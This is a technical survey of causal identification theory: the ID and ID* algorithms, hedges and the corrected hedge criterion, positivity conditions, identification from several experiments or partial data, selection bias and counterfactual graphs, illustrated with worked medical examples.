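|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without intervention, the two models can give different results for the same tosses, but both produce the same four combinations of values, each with probability 1/4. In both, the drug is independent of Y1 and Y2, and Y1 always equals Y2. If an intervention keeps everyone off the drug, Y1 and Y2 always agree in model 2 but differ half the time in model 1. The probability that both equal 1 is then 1/4 in model 1 and 1/2 in model 2.

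The argument for an arbitrary hedge has the same two parts, the first of which concerns the data without intervention. In model 1, each coin enters two variables, each with exactly one path to a root. The coin therefore counts twice in the parity of the roots and cancels, so that parity is always even. In model 2, the coins inside F′ cancel in the same way and no other coins reach the roots, so the parity is again always even.

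It remains to show that all outcomes with even root parity are equally likely. With n variables there are n − 1 coins and 2^(n−1) tosses, and different tosses always produce different outcomes. In model 1, this is because the remaining bidirected edges form no loop, so for any two different tosses, some variable receives an odd number of the coins on which they differ. At least one such variable has no other such variable among its ancestors, and its value must differ between the tosses. A similar argument works in model 2. Half of the 2^n conceivable outcomes have even root parity. That is also 2^(n−1), so each of them comes from exactly one toss. Both models therefore give each of these outcomes the same probability and all others probability zero.

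Setting X in model 1 cuts off everything that reached the roots through X. Because bidirected edges connect all of F and the roots are not ancestors of X, some coin has one end at X or an ancestor of X in F and the other end at a variable in F that is neither. That coin used to count twice in the parity of the roots and now counts once. Since the coin is fair, the parity is now odd with probability 1/2. In model 2, the variables in F′ never depended on anything outside F′, so the probability that the parity is odd stays 0.

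This proof still has a gap because outcomes with odd root parity have probability zero. The usual definition of identifiability compares only models in which every outcome is possible, and Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues give a pair of models with impossible outcomes that give different values for an effect that is identifiable under the usual definition. Shpitser and Pearl therefore modify both models. Each root gets an extra exogenous variable that flips the root's value with a small probability p. Since the change is the same in both models, their observational distributions still agree, and every outcome is now possible.

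The effects still differ. If p is 0.1 in the drug example, Y1 and Y2 differ when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This holds for both models without intervention and for model 2 under do(x). In model 1 under do(x), Y1 and Y2 already differed with probability 1/2, and the random flips don't change that probability.

If the roots are not the outcomes in the query, Shpitser and Pearl extend both models along the arrows from the roots to Y. Each variable on the way transmits the parity it receives, with a rare flip of its own, so the parity of Y also differs between the models. The functions of the remaining variables need not depend on the hedge.

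The proof relies on the freedom to choose the functions and the noise. A causal diagram does not exclude even implausible choices, such as blood pressure being the parity of two coins. Shpitser and Pearl state that every failure involves a hedge if one makes "no restrictions on the type of function that can appear". A researcher who knows more, for instance that every function is linear, can rule out the parity models, and an effect on which ID fails may then be identifiable. A later section covers such restrictions. The formulas that ID does return remain valid under them, because those formulas hold in every model with the diagram.

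ID remains complete under any restriction on the models that still allows the parity models. In the parity models, all variables are binary, and the noise consists of independent coin flips, fair or biased, each of which enters one or two functions. ID would therefore still be complete if only models of this kind were allowed.

### The published criterion and its correction

Shpitser and Pearl also gave a test, which they called the hedge criterion, that a researcher could apply to a diagram without running the algorithm. Under this criterion, P(y | do(x)) is unidentifiable if and only if the diagram contains a hedge for some P(y′ | do(x′)), where y′ is a subset of y and x′ is a subset of x. The criterion is Corollary 3 in their 2006 paper and Theorem 19 in their 2008 paper.

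Shpitser explained in 2023 that the criterion is false, and credited Ema Perkovic with bringing a counterexample to his attention. The counterexample's diagram has the edges W → A1 → Y and A2 → Y, with W ↔ A2 and W ↔ Y. For example, a doctor might set the dose of a drug (A1) according to a test result (W), and both the dose and the patient's exercise (A2) affect recovery (Y). Patients' attitudes to health may influence both their exercise and their test result, and the severity of the disease may influence both the test result and recovery.

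The effect of exercise alone, P(y | do(a2)), is not identifiable. The larger c-forest is {W, A2, Y} and the smaller one is {W, Y}, and both have roots W and Y. W has a path to Y through the dose that avoids A2.

The criterion implies that P(y | do(a1, a2)) is not identifiable either, since {A2} is a subset of {A1, A2}. But if an experimenter also sets the dose, the test result no longer influences recovery. ID then succeeds. Line 3 adds W to the intervention, and line 7 restricts the problem to {W, A2, Y}. In that smaller diagram W has no children, so line 2 sums it out, which leaves A2 → Y without shared noise. Line 6 returns

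P(y | do(a1, a2)) = Σ_w P(y, a2 | a1, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(a2 | a1, w) P(w).

The parity models for the hedge make the difference concrete. Let W and A2 share the coin U1, and let W and Y share the coin U2. Both models set A2 = U1 and A1 = W, and the other two functions are as follows (before softening):

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | parity of U1 and U2 | U2 |
| Y | parity of A1, A2 and U2 | parity of A1 and U2 |

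Without intervention, Y is always 0 in both models. Under do(a2), Y is 1 half the time in model 1 and never in model 2, so the pair shows that the effect of do(a2) on Y is not identifiable. The pair does not show this for do(a1, a2), because the coin U2 then enters Y exactly once in both models and Y is 1 half the time in both.

The mistake is allowing a subset of the interventions. Taking a subset of the outcomes is valid, because the effect on y′ can be computed from the effect on all of y by summing over the other outcomes. But additional interventions can cut the path that made a root relevant. Every unidentifiable effect does have a hedge, so a researcher who relied on the criterion may have given up on an identifiable effect but would not have accepted an unidentifiable one.

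Shpitser replaces the criterion with three equivalent conditions. Let Y* again consist of Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids X. ID fails on P(y | do(x)) if and only if:

1. The diagram contains a hedge for P(y | do(x)) itself, with all of x and y.
2. For some c-component D of the part of the diagram inside Y*, no sequence of fixings removes every variable outside D.
3. For some such D, the smallest set that contains D and that fixing can reach is larger than D.

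When the fixing procedure gets stuck, the remaining variables are the set in condition 3, which together with D forms the hedge in condition 1.

ID is unaffected because it never uses the criterion and works with the whole intervention from the start. A failed run yields a hedge for the original query, by the argument above for line 5. The parity construction then shows that the effect cannot be computed.

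But the false version spread. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) restates it as a theorem. Shpitser and Pearl used the same wording in their criterion for conditional effects, and that criterion reduces to the false statement when there is no evidence to condition on.

*Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected form to study when several variables can be merged into one without changing which effects are identifiable. If the merged diagram has no directed cycles, an effect that is identifiable there is also identifiable in the original. The converse can fail because merging may create a hedge. For example, in the diagram with X → T1, T2 → Y and X ↔ T2, X has no effect on Y, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y). Merging T1 and T2 into T gives X → T → Y with X ↔ T, where {X, T} and {T} form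 a hedge for P(y | do(x)). The paper gives conditions on the merged group that prevent this. One is that every parent of the group has a directed path through it to every child of the group. Here X has no such path to Y.

### What to measure when a run fails

Hedges also show which new measurements would help. Väänänen and colleagues study two ways of adding a measured variable N to a diagram. One replaces an arrow A → B with A → N → B, where N represents everything that carries the influence. The other replaces a bidirected edge A ↔ B with A ← N → B, where N represents the common causes. Because N has no bidirected edges, it cannot belong to a hedge, so replacing an edge removes every hedge that used it. Measuring N makes the effect identifiable if and only if the replaced edge belongs to every hedge for the query.

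The drug example has only one hedge for the joint effect, and it uses all three edges. The hospital could therefore compute the effect if it also measured any one of stress, salt in the diet, or whatever carries the drug's effect on blood pressure. If X has two children that influence Y and shares noise with each of them separately, no single edge is in every hedge, so measuring one more variable is not enough.

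ID cannot find these edges directly because it stops at the first failure. Väänänen and colleagues modified it to continue through the other branches of line 4 and collect every failed pair. An edge is a candidate only if, in every pair, removing it would either leave some variable without children or disconnect the bidirected edges. With n variables, there are at most 2n − 2 candidates. The algorithm adds N to each in turn and runs ID again. On dense diagrams with 160 variables, the median run was 1,896 times faster than trying every edge.

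They also checked every unidentifiable effect of one variable on another in diagrams with two to six variables, all of them ancestors of the outcome, which came to more than 469 million cases. One addition was enough in all cases with two variables, 92.3% with three and 55.2% with six. At six variables, 31.0% of cases could be solved only by replacing an arrow, 9.1% only by replacing a bidirected edge, and 15.2% by either. These are shares of possible diagrams, which may differ from the diagrams that researchers draw.

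If no feasible measurement helps, a researcher can run an experiment on some of the other variables. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022) looks for the cheapest set of variables to intervene on. It uses a simpler definition of a hedge for a c-component S: a larger set that contains S, is connected by bidirected edges, and in which every member has a directed path to S inside the set. Intervening on a variable outside S destroys every hedge that contains it, so the researcher has to intervene on at least one variable outside S in each hedge. These must include every parent outside S that shares noise with a member of S, because that parent and S together form a hedge.

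Finding the minimum-cost set is NP-complete, and a diagram can have exponentially many hedges. Akbari and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them all. It finds the minimum-cost set for the hedges found so far and tests whether that set makes the effect identifiable. If not, it searches for a hedge that the set missed and tries again. In simulations it usually needed only a few rounds.

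## Inputs from experiments or partial data, and the positivity condition

Shpitser and Pearl added random flips to their parity models to ensure positivity, meaning that every combination of observed values has positive probability. ID's formulas also depend on positivity because they contain conditional probabilities, which are undefined when the conditioning event has probability zero. A published algorithm that extended ID to experimental data was unsound without positivity, and the proof that the algorithm was complete failed when positivity was required.

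### What positivity requires of the noise

The functions in a structural causal model are deterministic, so a combination of observed values is possible only if some value of the noise produces it. Positivity therefore requires the noise to be able to produce every combination. Each noise value produces exactly one combination, so with n binary variables the noise must have at least 2^n values. The parity models for a hedge with n variables have n − 1 coins, which can land in only 2^(n−1) ways, so they need the extra flips to satisfy positivity.

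Positivity concerns only the observed variables. In the model where the carriers of an unobserved gene are exactly the people who smoke, there can be no non-smoking carriers, but positivity still holds because every combination of smoking, tar and cancer occurs.

If positivity holds without intervention, it also holds in every experiment. Suppose the noise value u produces the combination v. If an experimenter sets X to the value it has in v, then u still produces v, because all the other functions receive the same inputs. So each combination is at least as likely under the matching intervention as without one.

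Some reasonable models violate positivity. In an example from *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024), a student's average determines the letter grade, so most combinations of the two never occur in the data. Chen and Darwiche therefore make positivity constraints an input to the problem, alongside the diagram and the data. Each constraint has the form P(S | Z) > 0, which means that every value of S occurs with every value of Z that occurs at all. Adding constraints rules out some models, so more effects become identifiable.

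Without constraints, hardly any effect is identifiable. If X is always 0 in the diagram X → Y without shared noise, Y could be 0 regardless of X, or Y could equal X. Both models produce the same data but give different results for do(X=1). Chen and Darwiche prove more generally that if a treatment has a directed path to an outcome that avoids the other treatments, the effect is not identifiable unless the constraints guarantee that every value of the treatment occurs.

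### Where ID divides by a probability

Lines 6 and 7 of ID multiply terms of the form P(v_i | all the variables before V_i). Each of these is a ratio, such as P(y | x, z) = P(x, z, y) / P(x, z). The fixing procedure divides by a conditional probability at every step, and IDC divides once more at the end. Positivity ensures that none of these denominators is zero.

The smoking example shows what can happen otherwise. The front-door formula averages the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers who have the same amount of tar. Suppose now that no non-smoker has tar, and that the other numbers stay the same. The data then contain no cancer rate for non-smokers with tar. If q is that unknown rate, the formula gives

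P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × q) = 0.32 + 0.4q.

In the model where the carriers are exactly the smokers, q is the cancer rate of non-carriers with tar. Since such people never appear in the data, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the effect could be anything from 0.32 to 0.72. A program that treated the missing rate as zero would report 0.32 without warning.

An effect can be identifiable even if some combinations of values never occur. Suppose that Z influences X and Y, X influences Y, and a researcher observes all three. The effect of X on Y is then Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). Chen and Darwiche point out that this requires only P(X | Z) > 0. If Z is age, X is treatment and Y is death, each treatment must occur in every age group, but the effect is still identifiable if nobody in the youngest group dies.

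Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues credit Shpitser and Pearl with a general condition of this kind, and state that the rules of do-calculus remain sound and complete under it. The condition requires every combination of treatments to have positive probability given any values of the treatments' observed parents. For the age example, this is the same as the condition that Chen and Darwiche give.

But it is too weak for the smoking diagram. Smoking has no observed parents there, so the condition requires only that both smokers and non-smokers exist. The example with the unknown rate q meets this requirement, yet the data do not determine the effect. The condition restricts the treatments in the query, whereas ID also conditions on other variables, such as tar. The positivity that ID requires therefore depends on which conditional probabilities it computes in a particular run. Chen and Darwiche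 call the constraints behind ID "somewhat intricate" and apply ID only when every combination of values is possible.

The observed distribution can also determine an effect on which ID fails. As *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) points out, ID's failure means that at least one positive distribution leaves the effect undetermined, but others may determine it. In the graph X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z, for example, the effects of X on Z and on Y are not identifiable. But if Y is independent of Z in the data, then P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) P(y | z) = P(y), regardless of how X affects Z.

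### Combining several experiments

Akbari and colleagues' method helps a researcher choose which experiments to run, but researchers often have to work with experiments that other people chose. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019) studied this problem, which they call g-identifiability (gID), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*. The input is a diagram and a list of sets of variables. For each set Z on the list, the researcher knows the distribution of all the variables under do(z), for every value z. The list may or may not include the empty set, which stands for observational data.

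They give the example of patients who have both diabetes and high blood pressure. One trial randomised a blood-pressure drug (X1), and another randomised a diabetes drug (X2). Both trials recorded blood pressure (W) and cardiovascular disease (Y). Doctors want to know P(y | do(x1, x2)), but nobody has run a trial that sets both drugs.

In some diagrams the two trials are enough. Suppose, for example, that X1 affects Y only through W and that X2 affects Y directly. Unmeasured factors influence both X1 and W, and others influence both X2 and Y. Then

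P(y | do(x1, x2)) = Σ_w P(w | do(x1)) × P(y | do(x2), w).

The first trial shows how X1 changes blood pressure. The second shows how common the disease is at each level of blood pressure among people who take X2. Observational data would not be enough, because X1 and W form a hedge and so do X2 and Y.

The algorithm starts like ID and splits the effect into one factor per c-component. For each factor, it tries the experiments one at a time. An experiment is usable if the experimenter did not set any variable in the component. The algorithm treats that experiment's results as observational data and runs the rest of ID on them. If it can compute every factor, it multiplies them and sums as usual. In the example, the factor for W comes from the first trial and the factor for Y from the second. With m experiments and n variables, the running time grows at most in proportion to m × n^4.

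Experiments do not always contain more information than observational data. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim describe an internet company whose experiments always set two features of its website at once. If both features influence the same outcome, such experiments do not determine the effect of changing only one, because they never show how the other feature would vary if the company did not set it.

Experiments may not even determine the observational distribution. Suppose a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1, determines both R1 and R2. In one model both variables equal the flip, and in the other R1 equals the flip and R2 is its opposite. If an experimenter sets either variable, the other is 1 half the time in both models. Without intervention, R1 and R2 always agree in the first model and never agree in the second.

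### Two drugs that patients always take together

Lee, Correa and Bareinboim's definition of g-identifiability does not require positivity. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues showed that Lee et al.'s algorithm is unsound under that definition, because it returns formulas for effects that the data do not determine.

Their example needs only observational data. The diagram is X1 → Y1 and X2 → Y2 with X1 ↔ X2 and Y1 ↔ Y2. We can think of X1 and X2 as drugs and of Y1 and Y2 as symptoms. The algorithm returns

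P(y1, y2 | do(x1, x2)) = P(y1 | x1, x2) × P(y2 | y1, x1, x2).

Now consider two models in which U1 and U2 are fair coins and both drugs equal U1, so that every patient takes both drugs or neither. Each symptom either matches U2 or is its opposite, with these probabilities of a match:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 1/3 | 2/3 without drug 1, 1/3 with it |
| Y2 | 1/3 without drug 2, 2/3 with it | 2/3 |

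The symptoms agree if both match U2 or neither does. The probability of agreement is:

| X1, X2 | Share of patients | Agreement in model 1 | Agreement in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 0, 1 | none | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 1, 0 | none | 5/9 | 4/9 |

In model 1 the second drug makes agreement less likely, and in model 2 the first drug does. No patient takes only one drug, so the data cannot show which one is responsible. The formula for do(x1=0, x2=1) conditions on patients who take only the second drug, and there are none.

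When the symptoms agree, both are 0 in half the cases, so P(Y1=0, Y2=0 | do(x1=0, x2=1)) is 2/9 in model 1 and 5/18 in model 2. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues give 4/9 and 5/9 for these, but those are the probabilities that Y1 = Y2. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, since the models differ either way.

If even a small share of patients took each drug alone, the formula would be defined and correct. The problem could still arise in a small sample, where some possible combinations may not appear.

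### Repairing the proof of completeness

Adding positivity to the definition makes the algorithm sound, but it invalidates the original proof of completeness. That proof constructs two models that agree on every available experiment and disagree on the effect, but both models violate positivity because they give some combinations of values zero probability.

For X → R with a shared fair coin U, the construction uses two models in which X = U. In the first, R is 1 exactly when X = 0 and U = 1. In the second, R is always 0. Without intervention, X always equals U, so R is 0 in both models. Under do(X=0), R is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

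In larger diagrams, every value of the noise forces at least one root to be 0 in each available experiment, though which root can vary. Random flips of the roots, like those Shpitser and Pearl used, would not be enough to repair these models, because the treatments can also depend on one another too closely. In one case that Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues examine, a treatment T2 contains an exact copy of another treatment, T3. Any combination in which the copy differs from T3 has probability zero, which violates even the weaker condition on treatments.

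Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues therefore gave a new proof. Their main theorem shows that, under positivity, the available experiments determine the factor for a single c-component S if and only if at least one experiment that does not intervene on any variable in S determines it by itself. Combining experiments therefore cannot determine a factor that none of them determines alone. The resulting algorithm takes much the same steps as the original one, checking each component against each experiment with the ordinary test for ID.

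In the example of the two trials, suppose that an unmeasured variable such as diet also influences both blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. W and Y then belong to the same component, so a single trial would have to supply the factor for both. The two trials are no longer enough, because the trial of X1 leaves the hedge formed by X2, W and Y, and the trial of X2 leaves the one formed by X1, W and Y. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim call such an overlay of hedges, one for each usable experiment, a thicket.

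To prove that the condition is necessary, Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues build two models that differ only in the distribution of one noise variable, U0, which links S to a variable outside it. U0 has finitely many values, so each available probability and the effect are weighted averages of numbers, one for each value of U0. They choose the functions so that two values of U0 give the same numbers in every available distribution but different numbers for the effect. In model 1, all values of U0 are equally likely. Model 2 shifts a little probability from one of the two values to the other, which changes the effect but none of the available distributions.

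Positivity holds because every root takes each of its values with at least a small probability, whatever its inputs are. Each root in this construction has at least six values, whereas all the variables in the parity models are binary. The proof therefore does not show that the algorithm remains complete when every variable is known to be binary.

Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023) found in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* that two earlier completeness proofs for conditional effects from several experiments also used models that violate positivity. They gave a new algorithm and proved it sound and complete under positivity. Like IDC, it first moves as much of the evidence as possible into the intervention, then solves a gID problem.

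### Partial data and the limits of do-calculus

In gID, every experiment measures all the variables that it does not set. Researchers often have less data, such as several surveys that each cover a few variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash call identification from such inputs universal identifiability. Each input is a distribution P(a | do(b)), where A and B together need not include all the variables.

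Their definition of completeness allows a derivation to use ordinary algebra as well as the rules of do-calculus and probability, but each step must rewrite terms already in the expression. They confirm that do-calculus is complete in this sense for ID, gID and conditional gID. The proof writes each step of the known algorithms, such as summing out variables or splitting a distribution into c-components, as a sequence of rule applications.

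Do-calculus is not complete for universal identifiability. The counterexample is the diagram W ← X ← U → Z → T, in which only U is unobserved. The known distributions are P(X, Z), P(X, T) and P(Z, W), and the query is P(W, T). Neither the data nor the query involves an intervention.

Suppose X is smoking, W coughing, Z drinking and T poor sleep, and three surveys cover the same 4,000 people. In the first, 1,200 people both smoke and drink, 800 only smoke, 800 only drink and 1,200 do neither. In the second, 1,100 smokers and 900 non-smokers sleep badly. In the third, 1,100 drinkers and 900 non-drinkers cough. How many people both cough and sleep badly?

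Let b1 be the share of smokers who cough and b0 the share of non-smokers who do. According to the diagram, drinking makes no difference to coughing once we know whether someone smokes. Hence

1,200 × b1 + 800 × b0 = 1,100 (drinkers who cough)

800 × b1 + 1,200 × b0 = 900 (non-drinkers who cough)

The solution is b1 = 0.75 and b0 = 0.25. Sleep also makes no difference to coughing among smokers or among non-smokers, so 0.75 × 1,100 + 0.25 × 900 = 1,050 people both cough and sleep badly.

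If smoking and drinking were independent, with 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the two equations would have the same left side. Many pairs b1, b0 would solve them, but this would not affect the answer. For any numbers b_x that solve the equations,

Σ_x b_x P(x, t) = Σ_x Σ_z b_x P(x, z) P(t | z) = Σ_z P(z, w) P(t | z).

The right side does not contain b_x, so every solution gives the same value of P(w, t). The three surveys therefore always determine P(W, T), even when they do not determine how many smokers cough.

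No single formula gives this value in every case, however. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash prove this for formulas that are ratios of polynomials in the available probabilities. They write the two values of each variable as 1 and −1 and consider models in which

P(x, z) = (1 + c·x·z)/4, P(x, t) = (1 + p·x·t)/4 and P(z, w) = (1 + q·z·w)/4.

In these models, P(w, t) = (1 + (pq/c)·w·t)/4 if c is not zero. If c is zero, then X and Z are independent, p and q are also zero, and P(w, t) = 1/4. The survey example has c = 0.2 and p = q = 0.1, which gives P(W=1, T=1) = 1.05/4, or 1,050 people out of 4,000.

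Suppose that a ratio of two polynomials, N/D, gave P(W=1, T=1) in all these models. Where c is not zero, rearranging N/D = (1 + pq/c)/4 gives

pq × D = c × (4N − D).

Both sides are polynomials that agree over a range of values of c, p and q, so they must agree everywhere. When c = 0, the right side is zero, so D must be zero for all p and q. But then N/D is undefined in the model where c, p and q are all zero, which the formula was supposed to cover.

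Every do-calculus derivation yields a single expression that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and holds in every model with the diagram. No such expression exists here, so do-calculus cannot derive P(W, T).

This proof depends on the exceptional models in which X and Z are independent. Positivity keeps every probability above zero, but it does not exclude these models. Solving the equations requires dividing by P(X=1, Z=1) P(X=−1, Z=−1) − P(X=1, Z=−1) P(X=−1, Z=1), which is zero when X and Z are independent. A researcher who knew that smoking and drinking were related could safely use the formula with pq/c. The theorem does not settle whether do-calculus could derive that formula if the exceptional models were ruled out, though do-calculus has no rule for solving simultaneous equations. No known algorithm decides universal identifiability in general.

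### Selected samples and partly known diagrams

Completeness is also harder to establish when the data come from a selected group. Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables*, consider a cholesterol drug (X) whose effect on heart disease in the whole population is P(y | x). In a region where people have unusual diets and a higher genetic risk, the formula must instead adjust for diet, because selecting the region makes diet and genetic risk dependent. Their algorithm for such groups is sound, but they do not prove it complete. Lee, Ghassami and Shpitser (2024), in *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection*, study several data sets whose participants differ systematically. They prove that a complete method for correcting selection, followed by ID, can miss identifiable effects,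 and they conjecture that their own algorithm, which handles selection and identification together, is complete. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, do prove completeness for selected data when the researcher has learned only a graph that represents many possible diagrams. Their algorithm returns a formula valid for all those diagrams, and it fails only if the effect is unidentifiable in at least one of them.

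## The algorithm for counterfactual queries

ID and its extensions compute outcomes in one world at a time. A counterfactual query combines several worlds, such as the evening on which someone took an aspirin and the same evening without it. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012, originally 2007), Shpitser and Pearl asked which of these queries a researcher could answer with the diagram and the results of every possible experiment. Their algorithm, ID*, either expresses the query in terms of experimental results or reports failure, and they proved it complete.

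"Every possible experiment" means that we know the joint distribution of all the variables after an experimenter sets any subset of them to any values. No researcher has this much data, but assuming it lets us treat the problem of combining worlds separately from the problem of computing intervention effects, which ID already handles. One can run ID* first and then use ID to try to compute each experimental distribution from observational data.

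The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that nobody can test counterfactuals directly and that researchers should therefore avoid them. Shpitser and Pearl replied that experiments can determine some counterfactual probabilities but not others, and that their algorithm shows which. The algorithm assumes that the diagram's claims about noise hold across worlds as well as within one. The next section examines this assumption.

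A few counterfactuals need no diagram. In the medical example with unobserved resistance, suppose we want to know how many of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug. Let X = 1 for patients who took the drug and Y = 1 for those who survived. Then

P(Y_1 = 1) = P(Y_1 = 1, X = 1) + P(Y_1 = 1, X = 0).

For patients who took the drug, Y_1 equals the observed outcome Y. In an experiment, 25% of patients given the drug survived, and according to records, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived. So 3.5% of all patients went without the drug but would have survived with it. Since 71% of patients went without it, about 5% of untreated patients would have survived with the drug, while 32% actually survived without it.

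This subtraction works because X has only two values. If there were three doses, an experiment with one dose would give only the combined figure for the patients who took the other two. A causal diagram can help separate the figures for those two groups.

### Merging the worlds into one graph

In 1994 Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed the twin network, a single graph that joins the diagrams of the actual and the hypothetical world through their shared noise. For someone who took no aspirin, the actual copy has an arrow from A = false to the headache H, and the hypothetical copy has an arrow from A* = true to H*. A bidirected edge between H and H* represents their shared noise. Anyone who knows the whole model can compute the answer from the twin network with standard methods for probabilistic networks.

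A query can involve more than two worlds. Shpitser and Pearl consider a patient who took dose x′ of drug X and dose d of drug D. We also know that an intermediate symptom Z takes the value z in response to dose d. How likely would symptom Y be if the patient had taken dose x of the first drug? If we write y_x for the event that Y takes the value y under do(x), this is

P(y_x | x′, z_d, d).

The diagram is X → W → Y and D → Z → Y, with X ↔ Y. The parallel worlds graph has one copy of the diagram for the actual world, one for the world under do(x) and one for the world under do(d), again with shared noise, so it has 15 nodes for five variables.

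Some of these nodes represent the same random variable. For example, drug X does not influence Z, so Z and Z_x are always equal. As a result, d-separation can miss an independence. Given Z, Y_x is independent of D_x, because Z_x lies between them and equals Z. But the path D_x → Z_x → Y_x is still open in the graph, because Z and Z_x are separate nodes.

A procedure called make-cg removes the duplicates and produces the counterfactual graph:

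1. Draw the parallel worlds graph for the query.
2. Go through the variables, causes before effects, and compare the copies of each one. Merge two copies if they have the same function and the same noise, and if each parent of one is the same variable as the matching parent of the other or has the same value.
3. Rename the variables in the query to match the merged nodes. If the query gives two different values to one merged node, report an inconsistency.
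4. Delete every node that is not an ancestor of a variable in the query.

In step 2, the values of the parents can come from observation or intervention. If a patient took dose d anyway, forcing them to take it changes nothing, so Z_d equals Z for that patient. This would not hold for patients who took a different dose. The merged graph therefore describes only cases in which the evidence in the query is true.

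In the example, D merges with D_x, and X with X_d, because the variables in each pair have no observed parents and share their noise. W and W_d merge because their parents have merged. W_x stays separate because its parent has the value x and the patient took x′. Z, Z_x and Z_d merge because D has the value d in every world. Y merges with Y_d but not with Y_x, whose parent W_x differs from W. The query becomes P(y_x | x′, z, d). Its ancestors are X, D, Z, W_x, Y_x and the constant x, so step 4 deletes W and Y.

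The counterfactual graph is itself the diagram of a causal model, except that some of its variables have identical functions. Shpitser and Pearl can therefore reuse d-separation, the factorisation into c-components and the rules of do-calculus.

### The nine lines of ID*

ID* takes the diagram and a conjunction of counterfactual events, such as "y_x and x′". It goes through these lines in order:

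1. If the conjunction is empty, return 1.
2. If it contains an event in which X takes one value although an intervention sets it to another, return 0.
3. If it contains an event in which X takes the value to which an intervention sets it, drop the event and call ID* on the rest. Such an event is always true.
4. Run make-cg to get the counterfactual graph and the renamed conjunction.
5. If make-cg reports an inconsistency, return 0. For example, if X has no influence on Y, then Y_x and Y are the same variable and cannot have different values.
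6. If the counterfactual graph has several c-components, call ID* once for each, with an intervention that sets all the other variables in the graph. Multiply the answers and sum over the variables in the graph that are not in the conjunction. Constants belong to no c-component.
7. Otherwise the graph is a single c-component, and one of the last two lines applies.
8. If a subscript sets some variable to x, and another subscript or an observation gives the same variable a different value x′, fail.
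9. If there is no such conflict, combine all the subscripts into one intervention and return the probability of the remaining values under it.

Line 9 applies when the subscripts agree, so that one intervention can carry out all the interventions in them. Adding an intervention from one variable's subscript to another's then changes nothing, because either the second subscript already includes it or it cannot affect the second variable. All the variables in the component can therefore be treated as belonging to the same world, and a single experiment gives their joint distribution.

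*Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (Tikka, 2022) traces the algorithm on P(y_x, x′, z_d, d). After make-cg, the c-components are {X, Y_x}, {W_x}, {Z} and {D}, so line 6 splits the problem into four calls. Three of them involve one variable each and return P(w | do(x)), P(z | do(d)) and P(d) at line 9.

In the fourth call, Y has the subscript x, z, w, d and X has the subscript z, w, d. A literal reading of line 8 finds a conflict, because the subscript of Y contains x and the observed value of X is x′. But X influences Y only through W, and an intervention now sets W, so x is irrelevant to Y. Once we drop it, line 9 returns P(y, x′ | do(z, w)). Tikka points out that the formal version of ID* does not include this removal of redundant subscripts, although Shpitser and Pearl do it in a worked example. Without it, the algorithm would fail on queries that it should answer.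 The four calls together give

P(y_x, x′, z_d, d) = Σ_w P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) P(w | do(x)) P(z | do(d)) P(d).

If the first drug also influenced Y directly, the diagram would have an arrow X → Y and the x in the subscript of Y would matter. The call would then fail at line 8.

### Evidence from several worlds

IDC* computes a counterfactual probability given evidence, which can itself come from several worlds. It resembles IDC, the algorithm for conditional effects:

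1. Run ID* on the evidence alone. If the result is 0, report that the query is undefined.
2. Run make-cg on the outcome and the evidence together.
3. If it reports an inconsistency, return 0.
4. Look for a variable in the evidence that has no open back-door path to the outcome. If there is one, remove it from the evidence, add its value as an intervention to the outcome variables that descend from it, and start again.
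5. If there is none, run ID* on the outcome and the remaining evidence together, and divide the result by its sum over the outcome.

Line 1 of IDC* runs ID* on the evidence to detect whether it is impossible. IDC needs no such check, because positivity makes every combination of observed values possible. Positivity in the actual world does not extend to combinations of values from different worlds. For example, if X does not influence Y, the evidence "Y = 0, and Y = 1 under do(x)" is impossible in every model with the diagram. If ID* only fails to identify the probability of the evidence, IDC* continues.

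For the two-drug query, line 4 moves Z from the evidence to the intervention. D then has no influence on the outcome and drops out, which leaves P(y_{x,z} | x′). X cannot move, because X ↔ Y is an open back-door path. Line 5 therefore calls ID* on the joint probability of y_{x,z} and x′. The c-components are {X, Y_{x,z}} and {W_x}, and the result is

P(y_x | x′, z_d, d) = Σ_w P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) P(w | do(x)) / P(x′).

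Dividing the earlier joint formula by the probability of the evidence gives the same expression, since P(z | do(d)) and P(d) cancel.

We can go one step further and run ID on each part. This gives P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) = P(x′) P(y | x′, w, z) and P(w | do(x)) = P(w | x), so observational data are enough:

P(y_x | x′, z_d, d) = Σ_w P(y | x′, w, z) P(w | x).

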